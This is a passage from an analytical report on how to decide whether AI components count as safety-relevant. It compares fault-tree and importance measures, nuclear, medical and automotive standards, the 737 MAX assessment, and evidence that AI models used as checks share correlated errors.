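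It gives a strange result in the tumour case, where neither the tool nor the radiologist's reading counts as safety-relevant. If the tool misses a cancer, a radiologist who is working properly catches it. If the radiologist misses a cancer, a working tool flags it and the radiologist orders tests. Yet these two readings are the patient's only protection, and if both failed every time, nobody would find any of the cancers.

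The same happens with the gas appliance if it has a safety valve. The combustion optimiser passes the single-fault test because of the valve, and the valve passes because the optimiser normally keeps combustion safe. A maker could take a dangerous component out of the regulated category by adding a cheap backup, and the backup's maker could then use the same argument for the backup.

Engineers have good reasons to examine single failures when they *design* something. US design criteria for nuclear plants require important safety systems to keep working after any single failure, and a plant that meets this requirement has backups where it needs them. The operator still can't neglect the backups, because the plant meets the requirement only while they work. Checking single failures also takes less work than checking combinations. A product with 200 components has 200 single failures to check,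 but 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three.

### Sets of failures

Fault trees make the larger job manageable. A fault tree is a diagram with the accident at the top and its possible causes below, joined by AND where the accident needs all of them and by OR where any one is enough. Suppose a patient goes untreated if the hospital loses the radiologist's report, or if the tool and the radiologist both miss the tumour. The analyst works down the tree, putting causes joined by AND into the same set and starting a new set for each cause joined by OR. This tree gives two sets:

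- the hospital loses the report
- the tool misses the tumour, and the radiologist misses it too

Both are minimal cut sets. A lost report together with a miss by the tool would also leave the patient untreated, but that set is not minimal because the lost report alone is enough.

Under a set-based test, a component is safety-relevant if its failure belongs to at least one minimal cut set. Such a set of failures is sufficient for the accident, but would not be sufficient without every failure in it. Wright's NESS test has the same structure but applies to actual failures rather than possible ones. Under the set-based test, the tool and the radiologist's reading both count as safety-relevant, and so do the gas optimiser and its valve. The AI Act does not require assessors to use such a test, but the test fits the Act's definition, which covers components whose failure "endangers" people, better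 than a procedure that clears every component with a backup.

The test depends on the tree, which contains only what the analyst thought of. An investigator may learn from a log that the radiologist had turned off the second screen, but that event belongs to no cut set if nobody put it into the tree.

### Too many sets

The set-based test needs a cut-off, because without one nearly every component would pass it. Suppose a river floods a road at night, a car's radio fails just before the traffic warning, the navigation system has no record of the flood, the council has put up no barrier, and the driver sees the water too late. If each of these failures was necessary, the radio belongs to a minimal cut set for drowning. With enough imagination, one could construct a similar case for the toy's music recommender.

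Ignoring sets with more than a certain number of failures can exclude sets that are more likely than those kept. If failures are independent, three that each happen 10% of the time coincide once in 1,000 cases, while two that each happen 1% of the time coincide once in 10,000. The count also depends on how the analyst divides the product. An analyst who treats a vehicle's three obstacle detectors as one "detection system" finds a single failure that causes a collision, while one who treats them separately finds only combinations of failures that do.

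Another option is to ignore sets that are too improbable. Nuclear engineers do this because their risk models contain far too many sets to keep. In its draft of a widely used guideline, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American industry's trade association, recommends a limit five orders of magnitude below the total. If the model puts serious damage to the reactor core at once in 100,000 years, analysts may drop sets rarer than once in 10 billion years. NEI also warns that the limit may exclude every set containing a very reliable component, because those sets are all very improbable, even though the risk would rise steeply if that component failed.

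### Three measures of importance

Instead of excluding sets, one can measure how much each component matters and exclude those that matter too little. Three common measures give quite different results for the tumour-detection tool. For simplicity, assume that the radiologist's misses are independent of the tool's, so the radiologist misses 10% of cancers whether or not the tool misses them. (A radiologist who relied on the tool missed 40% of the cancers that the tool missed.) The probability that a patient with cancer goes untreated is then 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.

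If the tool missed every cancer, the risk would be 0.10, because only the radiologist would be left to catch them. If it missed none, the risk would be zero.

- *Birnbaum importance* is the risk if the component fails minus the risk if it works. For the tool, it is 0.10 − 0 = 0.10.
- *Risk achievement worth* (RAW) is the risk if the component always fails divided by the present risk. For the tool, it is 0.10 / 0.005 = 20.
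- *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of the present risk that comes from minimal cut sets containing the component. The only cut set here contains the tool, so the value is 1.

The table shows what happens to these numbers when the tool or the radiologist improves.

| Component | Risk per patient | Birnbaum | RAW | Fussell-Vesely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 0.005 | 0.10 | 20 | 1 |
| Radiologist | 0.005 | 0.05 | 10 | 1 |
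| Tool, if it missed only 0.5% of cancers | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 200 | 1 |
| Tool, if the radiologist missed only 1% | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 20 | 1 |

A regulator can use Birnbaum importance to measure how dangerous it is for this component to fail, given how good the other safeguards are. A better radiologist makes each of the tool's misses less dangerous, so the value falls from 0.10 to 0.01, but the tool's own reliability doesn't affect it.

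RAW does almost the opposite. It rises to 200 when the tool improves, even though a miss is no more dangerous than before, and it doesn't change when the radiologist improves. RAW measures how much current safety depends on the component, so it helps an operator decide what to maintain most carefully. Fussell-Vesely importance is more useful for deciding what to improve. The tool and the radiologist both score 1 on it because perfecting either would remove all of the risk, so the scores are not shares of blame.

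Birnbaum importance seems the closest fit for the AI Act's failure route. The most sensible reading of the European Commission's remark about a "theoretical possibility" was to assume that the component fails and ask whether a realistic danger follows, and Birnbaum importance roughly quantifies this. The Commission's draft also refers to "the degree of influence the AI system exercises" over a product's hazards, but proposes no way to measure that influence.

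RAW and Fussell-Vesely importance have another weakness for this purpose, because both are ratios to the total risk, and someone has to choose what that total includes. If it also includes 95 patients in every 1,000 who go untreated for reasons unrelated to the scan, the present total is 100 patients instead of 5, and it would be 195 if the tool always failed. The tool's RAW drops from 20 to 1.95 and its Fussell-Vesely importance from 1 to 0.05, although nothing about the tool or the radiologist has changed. Its Birnbaum importance is still 0.10.

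But Birnbaum importance has the same main weakness as the but-for test. It is the probability that everything else is in a state where this one component decides the outcome, and that probability can be tiny because the other components are bad. Suppose each of the vehicle's three detectors independently misses 99% of pedestrians at night, and the vehicle needs two reports to brake. The camera decides the outcome only if exactly one of the other two detectors misses, which has a probability of 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02. A regulator who looked only at this number would conclude that none of the three detectors matters much. The camera's Fussell-Vesely importance, however, is about 0.99, because nearly every collision involves a pair of misses that includes the camera's. Where the backups are poor, a regulator should therefore also look at Fussell-Vesely importance, or assess the detectors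 as a group.

### Nuclear plants

US nuclear regulation is unusual in having numbers for the cut-off. Section 50.69 of the nuclear regulations, titled *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, lets operators choose to sort equipment by its importance to safety and then apply lighter testing and quality requirements to the less important items. A function is "safety significant" if its loss or degradation *could* have a significant adverse effect on risk, safety margins or defence in depth (the use of several layers of protection).

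The rule sorts equipment into four classes by combining this test with an older official label, "safety-related". A pump can turn out to matter a lot without the label, or little with it. Similarly, a lift-door control with no safety purpose can still be a safety component under the AI Act. Operators must categorise entire systems rather than selected components, which makes it harder to clear a single part in isolation.

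The rule itself contains no numerical thresholds. They come from the industry guideline, NEI 00-04, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has endorsed. In its draft, NEI makes a component a candidate for "safety-significant" if it exceeds any one of three values:

- a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.005, added up over all the ways the component can fail
- a RAW of 2 for the failure of that component
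- a RAW of 20 for a common-cause failure that disables it together with similar components

NEI's worked example shows why the last value is included. Because valves B and C can do valve A's job, the failure of A alone raises the risk by a factor of at most 1.7, which is below the cut-off of 2. A test based only on single failures might therefore clear each valve. But if all three fail to open for a shared reason, the risk rises 54-fold, so all three count as safety-significant. Valve A also qualifies through its Fussell-Vesely importance of about 0.011.

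When a component falls below all three cut-offs, analysts repeat the calculation with every human error probability set unusually high, and again with every one unusually low. They do the same for common-cause failures, in case an assumption in the model makes the component look less important than it is. A panel of experts in risk analysis, plant operation and design makes the final decision. If safety-related equipment stays below the cut-offs, an analyst still has to explain why it matters so little.

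NRC staff have questioned how firm such limits should be. NRC's *Regulatory Audit Report* describes a 2024 review of a proposed method for categorising pipes and other pressure-retaining parts. Staff asked how the method's "hard" risk thresholds accounted for uncertainty and how they covered rarer failures with worse consequences. The developers had tested the method's sensitivity with a factor of three, taken by analogy from NEI's guideline.

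The scheme has been stable for two decades. The current version of NRC's *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants*, which contains the endorsement, dates from May 2006, and a review in June 2025 left some issues for later, according to the document's record. Other parts of nuclear regulation are changing quickly. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would let operators use risk models more widely, for example to show that a plant change needs no prior approval. The final rule was due in December, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

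The tumour-detection tool would easily meet NEI's cut-offs, with a RAW of 20 and a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1. This is weak evidence, because the cut-offs refer to the risk of a whole nuclear plant, with thousands of components and many kinds of accident. The tumour example has only one kind of accident and one cut set, so anything in it would qualify.

### Medical software

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical-device software, uses a causal criterion instead of a number, namely whether the software can *contribute to* a hazardous situation. *Amendment 1* (2015) defines a hazardous situation as a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. The amendment also replaced "contributing factor to a hazard" with "contributing factor to a hazardous situation" in the introduction. The new wording suits a diagnostic tool, which doesn't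 create a tumour but can leave a patient exposed to it.

The word "contribute" covers even software that could not cause harm by itself, so the tool meets this condition however good the radiologist is. The standard limits the effect of this broad wording in a later step. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical-device makers, software belongs to the lowest class, A, if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation *or* if the remaining risk is acceptable once suitable risk controls are in place. Otherwise it belongs to class B if the possible injury is not serious, and to class C if it is serious or fatal. Software that the manufacturer has not classified counts as class C.

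The controls must be outside the software, and a radiologist's reading might be one of them. The tool could drop from class C to class A, but only if the manufacturer can show that the reading makes the remaining risk acceptable. That means judging how much protection this backup gives. The single-fault test requires no such judgement, because the backup is assumed to work.

The manufacturer also decides how finely to divide the software into parts. That is convenient for developers, but it gives the manufacturer some influence over which parts look important.

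*IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a guide by the software company IntuitionLabs updated in October, describes a draft second edition with two levels, one roughly equivalent to class A and one covering B and C. Reports of the draft's progress conflict. The engineering company Critical Software reports that the final-draft stage began in May 2026 and expects publication in the first half of 2027, but a national standards body's entry for IEC's *Health software* shows a project that had not yet produced its first committee draft. Until the new edition appears, manufacturers have to use the 2006 text with the 2015 amendment.

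### Cars

ISO 26262 covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It grades each dangerous malfunction by how severe the injury could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how easily the driver or someone else could avoid the harm. The grade determines how strict the development process has to be.

The standard also limits the size of the sets that engineers have to consider. A fault counts as safe if it can lead to harm only in combination with two or more other independent faults, unless the vehicle's safety concept makes that combination relevant. In the example of the three obstacle detectors, if the vehicle needs reports from two detectors to brake, any two misses cause a collision, so engineers have to consider each detector's fault. If one report is enough, a collision requires all three to miss, and each fault counts as safe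 by default. This default is reasonable for hardware that rarely fails, but much less so for three AI detectors that each miss one pedestrian in ten, because all three would miss one in 1,000 even if their errors were independent.

AI components also fit poorly into ISO 26262's definition of a hazard. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) quotes that definition, under which a hazard comes from a system malfunctioning relative to its intended design. This suits a car in which the danger usually comes from a part that has stopped working properly. But a pedestrian detector can miss someone even when every part works as designed, because it learned from too few similar images. The car industry therefore added a second standard, SOTIF, for dangers that arise from the limits of the intended function. The limitations of machine learning typically belong there, as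 the paper points out. A regulator who borrowed only ISO 26262's definition would leave out the most common way an AI component endangers people.

### Reports on medical devices

eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives US device makers 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if, were it to recur, the device or a similar one "would be likely to cause or contribute to" such harm.

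The American reporting duty depends on the malfunction, not on whether luck prevented harm. When a radiologist catches a tumour that the tool missed, there is no injury to attribute and nothing to report under the EU's definition of a serious incident. The American maker must still consider what the same malfunction would do to the next patient. The duty also covers similar devices, which moves it from one machine towards a kind of product, so a report about a single event can serve as evidence for classification.

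*21 CFR Part 803*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also uses broad causal wording. Its phrase "caused or contributed" includes cases in which a device "may have been a factor" in a death or injury. If three suppliers' detectors all failed, none of the suppliers could escape a duty worded this way by proving that its own failure made no difference.

The cut-off depends on what "likely" means. If the radiologist catches 90% of the tool's misses, a recurrence has a 10% chance of harming the patient, which most people wouldn't call likely. But the *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition* from UTMB, a Texas medical university, makes a malfunction reportable if the chance of death or serious injury on recurrence is "not remote", and a 10% chance of an untreated cancer is clearly not remote. This lower threshold seems better suited to a reporting duty, because a missing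 report may lead to deaths, which is far worse than some unnecessary paperwork.

| Regime | Question about a failure | Cut-off | Effect of other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear categorisation | How much does it add to the plant's risk? | Fussell-Vesely above 0.005, RAW above 2, or common-cause RAW above 20, then a panel | The risk model includes their chance of failing |
| IEC 62304 | Can the software contribute to a hazardous situation? | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Controls outside the software can lower the class |
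| ISO 26262 | How dangerous is the malfunction, and can someone still avoid the harm? | A graded scale; sets of three or more faults normally don't count | The driver's control can lower the grade |
| US device reports | Would it be likely to cause or contribute to serious harm if it recurred? | "Likely" | Not specified |

None of the four regimes excuses a component merely because it has a backup. They differ mainly in who judges the backup and how much evidence that judgment requires.

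### Estimating how often an AI component fails

The nuclear approach needs failure probabilities, which nuclear engineers can estimate from decades of records on pumps and valves. It is less clear that anyone can estimate them for a learned component, meaning one that gets its behaviour from training data instead of explicit rules. Worn valves fail more or less at random, but an AI tool usually gives the same output for the same scan, so its "probability of failure" describes how often difficult scans arrive. A new scanner or a different group of patients can change that frequency even if the software stays the same.

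The problem is manageable for common failures. If a tool misses 50 of 1,000 cancers in a test, its true miss rate on similar scans is probably between about 4% and 6.5%. That is precise enough for most classification decisions, provided the hospital's scans resemble the test scans.

The rates of rare failures are much harder to estimate. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes how the estimate then depends on one's view of probability. Suppose a braking system passes 300 tests without a failure. Someone who estimates probabilities only from observed frequencies would put the failure rate at 0. A Bayesian who started by treating all rates as equally plausible, then updated on the tests, would put it at about 0.3%. A cautious regulator might use the upper end of a 95% confidence range, which is about 1%.

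Ordinary testing would not close this gap for the most critical functions. To show with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 100 million hours, engineers would need about 300 million hours of testing without a failure. That would take one vehicle about 34,000 years, or a fleet of 1,000 vehicles about 34 years, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

The result also depends on which event the probability refers to. Suppose the gas optimiser fails in 1% of appliances a year, and the safety valve fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The chance that a particular household has an explosion this year is then 1 in 100,000, and a maker who wants a low classification would quote that figure. Across a million appliances, the expected number of explosions is ten a year, so at least one is almost certain.

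Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of choice "risk hacking". They are particularly worried about the estimate of zero, since a provider who counts only observed failures has a reason to collect less data. The cautious estimate reverses that incentive, because its upper limit falls from about 10% with 30 tests to about 1% with 300. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, because no single one suits every case. They also find that neither the AI Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines contain a specific method for calculating risk.

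Classification can avoid part of the problem, since Birnbaum importance doesn't require the component's own failure rate. An assessor assumes that the optimiser has failed and needs to know only how often the valve would fail as well. Similarly, manufacturers classifying software under IEC 62304 assume that it will fail. Gasiola and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the AI Act, which they argue implies a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator considers how bad the harm could be before spending effort on its probability. Multiplying probability by severity can make an extreme but improbable harm look like a minor risk.

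Some limit is still necessary. The optimiser's Birnbaum importance is 0.001, a hundredth of the tool's, but an explosion can kill a whole family. A fixed limit of 0.01 would include the tool and exclude the optimiser. A limit that falls as the possible harm becomes more severe could include both, and would still exclude the car radio. The exact limit depends on how much danger people are willing to accept, which failure statistics can't determine.

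With this method, the result also depends heavily on the estimate for the backup. A valve maker can test 10,000 valves and count how many stick, but a radiologist's 10% miss rate comes from reading scans without the tool, and it may not hold once the tool has reported that a scan is clear.

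## How much credit a redundant check deserves

Someone who classifies an AI component often has to decide whether it is less safety-relevant because a person or device would catch its errors. A radiologist who reads a scan after an AI tool has analysed it is a redundant check, and so is a valve that shuts off the gas when a combustion optimiser fails. Giving a check credit means putting the component in a lower category because of the check.

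The main argument for credit is that a good check reduces the danger. If the valve stops 999 of every 1,000 dangerous failures, an optimiser with a valve endangers far fewer households than one without, so the law should probably be less strict about it. Credit also encourages makers to build safeguards, since a maker who faces the same duties either way might leave the valve out to save money. And if regulators ignored every check, they would have to treat a spell-checker as dangerous, because it might garble a prescription that no pharmacist then read.

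The main argument against credit is that the check may not be there when the component fails. A hospital might buy the tool intending to have radiologists read every scan, then save money by letting them skip those the tool reports as normal. The tool's maker can't prevent this. A check can also be too slow, or depend so heavily on the component that the two fail together. Credit can also make the component worse, since a lower category usually means less testing. These are good reasons not to give credit automatically, but they don't show that a check never deserves any.

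### Conditions for credit

What matters is how well the check works *once the component has failed*. For that, at least five conditions have to hold:

- The check is independent of the component, so that whatever makes the component fail does not also defeat the check.
- There is enough time. A driver who needs ten seconds to take over cannot prevent a collision that is eight seconds away.
- There is enough information. A radiologist who sees the scan can find a tumour that the tool missed, but a family doctor who receives only the word "normal" cannot.
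- Whoever notices the error has the authority to act on it. A technician who spots a shadow but has no power to order more tests is not much of a safeguard.
- Someone has measured how often the check succeeds, under realistic conditions and on cases where the component is wrong.

The check's performance is hard to measure because a good component gives it few failures to catch. Among 1,000 patients with a cancer, the tool in the running example misses 50. If the radiologists miss 20 of those, their true miss rate after a false all-clear could plausibly be from 28% to 54%. Researchers can get more data by deliberately showing people wrong results, as the chest X-ray pilot did, though people may behave differently in an experiment. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals audit the errors of clinicians and AI systems on the same cases. According to the paper, no known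 reporting standard for clinical AI currently requires this.

### Dependence in the tumour example

In the invented figures, relying on the tool raises the radiologist's miss rate from 10% to 40% for cancers the tool missed. The table shows what happens if a regulator uses the wrong rate.

| | Radiologist independent of the tool | Radiologist relying on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the tool's misses that the radiologist also misses | 10% | 40% |
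| Patients harmed, out of all with a cancer | 0.5% | 2% |
| Birnbaum importance of the tool | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Risk achievement worth of the tool | 20 | 20 |

When the radiologist relies on the tool, each of the tool's misses becomes four times as dangerous, and Birnbaum importance rises accordingly. Risk achievement worth doesn't depend on how good the radiologist is, so a regulator who looked only at that number would not notice that the radiologist had become a much weaker check.

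Both rates of harm are well below the 10% that patients face without the tool, but this is poor evidence that the check works, because an accurate tool can produce a low rate on its own. Even if the radiologist never contradicted the tool, only 5% of patients would come to harm. If the radiologist misses 40% of the cancers that the tool misses, the tool would have to miss more than a quarter of all cancers before patients were worse off than without it.

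Two readers can also fail together without either relying on the other, simply because some tumours are hard to see. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two readers with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both wrong:

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. With error rates of 5% and 10%, independent readers both miss 0.5% of cancers. A correlation of only about 0.23 raises this to 2%, as much as reliance does in the example. The maximum is 5%, reached when the radiologist misses everything that the tool misses. The rate at which both fail is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten, even when each reader's accuracy is known.

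Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran an AI tool on old mammograms of 454 women who had developed a second breast cancer, and compared its results with the radiologists' original reports (*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*). The tool missed 183 of the cancers and the radiologists missed 211. Both missed the same 145 cancers, compared with about 85 if their misses had been independent.

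The radiologists found 53.5% of all the cancers but only 21% of those that the tool missed, so a regulator who used their overall detection rate would give them more than twice the credit they deserved. Reliance on the tool is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers ran it after the radiologists had read the mammograms. The gap probably arose partly because some of the cancers did not show on the mammogram at all. Doctors found those by ultrasound or MRI, and a second reader of the same mammogram could not have caught them.

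But the overlap was not complete. The tool found 66 cancers that the radiologists missed, and they found 38 that it missed, so each would have had some value as a check on the other. In a smaller sample, an approved AI tool did worse as a check on people, marking the right place for only 3 of 18 cancers that screening had missed, according to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*.

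When the second reader can see the first reader's marks, shared misses can reflect both difficult cases and the second reader's reliance on the first, and the two are hard to separate. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers missed 13 of the 316 cancers that the first reader had marked, but 32 of the 52 that the first reader had missed. The first readers included radiologists and an AI system.

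### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the main historical case of a safety assessment that gave too much credit to a human check. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. MCAS, the function that malfunctioned, was conventional flight-control software rather than AI. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviewed Boeing's assessment of MCAS while the accident investigations were still going on.

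The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

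Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. For normal flight, Boeing rated this failure "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating meant the failure was a remote possibility and could, for example, make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload. It also determined how strict the safety requirements were for the supporting equipment.

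The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Following Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes using two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor.

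Boeing tested these assumptions by having pilots fly a simulator in which the stabilizer moved as MCAS would have moved it. But it didn't simulate the faults that could set MCAS off, such as a false sensor reading. The pilots therefore didn't experience the other effects of a false reading, which also activates the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column, and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude displays disagree.

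On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times over six minutes, and the crew countered each push, though only partly for the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the nose was still heavy and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the electric motor was reconnected about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

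A different crew had the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. The captain turned the stabilizer motor off with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew then moved the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

The human check therefore worked on one of the three flights. Three flights are far too few to estimate a success rate, especially since we know about two of them because they crashed. But they show that Boeing could not assume pilots would respond immediately and correctly.

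The pilots had the authority to stop MCAS and switches that could do it. But they were not an independent check on the malfunction, because the false reading that activated MCAS also set off other warnings, which added to their workload and made it harder to tell which procedure to follow. Safety depended on how pilots respond to a moving stabilizer, a shaking control column and conflicting displays all at once, but Boeing had measured only their response to the moving stabilizer.

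The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming an immediate and correct response, and that the FAA develop methods for testing such assumptions. The need for methods was already clear in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry found no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design.

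A hazard rating is a prediction about what will follow a malfunction, so it should reflect what trained pilots actually do, even if they ought to do better. One might object that the crews should have followed the procedure and that a manufacturer is entitled to assume competent pilots, but whether the pilots were at fault hardly matters for classification. The report leaves that question open. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that it did not analyse the pilots' actions.

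### Devices that fail together

A device doesn't get tired or distracted, but two devices can still fail for one shared reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, explains how a fairly small common cause can dominate the risk. If $q_{cc}$ is the chance that a common cause defeats both safeguards, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their chances of failing independently otherwise, the chance that both fail is

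$$q_{cc}+(1-q_{cc})\,q_1q_2$$

Suppose each of two gas valves sticks once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If they fail independently, both stick once in a million times. Engineers describe dependence with a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that come from events disabling the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is typically 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment. At 5%, both valves stick about once in 20,000 times, roughly 50 times as often as if they were independent. The second valve is still well worth having, since it prevents about 95% of the accidents that one valve would allow, although an independent valve would prevent 99.9%.

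Engineers can reduce common causes of failure by using safeguards that work on different physical principles or have separate power supplies. For automated vehicles, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends using different kinds of sensor, but says this cannot entirely remove shared influences on their performance. Heavy snow, for example, can degrade both a camera and a lidar.

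A second copy of the same software offers no protection against a design error, because both copies contain it. Software engineers therefore tried having separate teams write different versions of a program. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) recounts research showing that engineers could not assume these versions would fail independently. The paper argues that the problem is worse for AI, because many AI systems share a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to different tasks.

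### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

A vehicle's three obstacle detectors may deserve less credit than three independent checks, even if they use different AI models, because the models can make the same errors. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested detection models on images from a driving simulator. On average, a single model got 19% of objects wrong, counting both misses and false detections. When they added a second and a third model of different designs, the share that every model got wrong fell to 10% and then 7%. If the three models had been equally accurate and their errors independent, it would have fallen to 0.7%.

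The kind of variety made a large difference. When the same model was given images from three cameras, it got 13% of objects wrong in all three. The first model and a close relative were both wrong on 16% of objects, while the first model and an unrelated one were both wrong on 8%. Different detectors therefore deserve real credit, but far less than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

Most of the other evidence concerns language models, which developers increasingly use to check other models' work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. A check that compares the models' answers would miss these errors.

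Taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was correct on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, $\bar{\phi}$, into an effective number of independent votes:

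$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. The difficulty of the items, measured by how much the people disagreed, accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall. Some of the models' "errors" may still be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

| Systems | All wrong together | If errors were independent |
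|---|---|---|
| AI tool and radiologists, on breast cancers (Jung and colleagues) | 32% | 19% |
| Two language models, on false claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | 13% | 9% |
| Three object detectors (Nagao and Machida) | 7% | about 0.7% |
| Nine language models, on sentence pairs (Kohli) | 5% | less than 0.1% |

Even measuring how often each pair of models fails together may not be enough to tell how often the whole group does. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same mathematics questions, and all of them failed on 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The exact gap is uncertain because the result rests on only 17 questions. However, Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails. For a vehicle with three detectors, engineers should therefore count how often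 all three fail together rather than infer it from tests of pairs.

Choosing a model from another company seems to add less independence to a check than a buyer might expect. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models also resembled each other even when their makers and designs differed. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), switching to a different model made failures less correlated in all six comparisons, but switching vendor as well had no consistent further effect. That experiment used only one replacement from the same vendor and one from another, so it isn't conclusive.

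Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The rate changed little because much of the total in the formula for joint errors comes from $p_1p_2$, which depends on how accurate each model is. A more accurate checker can therefore be worth more than one that differs more from the model it checks.

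There is some evidence of the same problem in medicine. *ClinEdge* (2026) reports results for seven AI systems on 32 clinical cases. All seven failed 11 of them, and on one hip X-ray they all missed the same second fracture. These were unusual cases on which AI systems tend to fail, so the failure rate is weak evidence about everyday scans, but these are the cases that most need a check.

If more accurate models do make more similar errors, then as AI improves, a model checked by another will fail less often, but the checker will catch a smaller share of its failures. The system can become safer overall while the checked model's Birnbaum importance rises, as in the tumour example.

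### How rules credit checks

Rules differ in how they credit checks. IEC 62304 lets controls outside medical software lower the software's safety class if the remaining risk is acceptable, and ISO 26262 gives a malfunction a lower grade if the driver can easily avoid the harm. In the United States, a clinician's review can help take software out of medical-device regulation.

Under a law of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), whose current version, issued on 29 January, replaced one from earlier that month. The CITI Program, a training provider, sets out the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

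- It does not analyse medical images or certain other signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a healthcare professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The tumour-detection tool fails the first criterion because it analyses images, so it is a medical device no matter how carefully the radiologist checks its results. Software that suggests a drug from a patient's written record might be exempt, provided the doctor can see what the suggestion is based on.

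In 2026 the FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. Previously, time-critical software automatically failed a different criterion. According to the National Law Review, the FDA now considers time pressure and the level of automation when deciding whether a clinician can review a recommendation independently. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), thinks the overall approach is unchanged and points out that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

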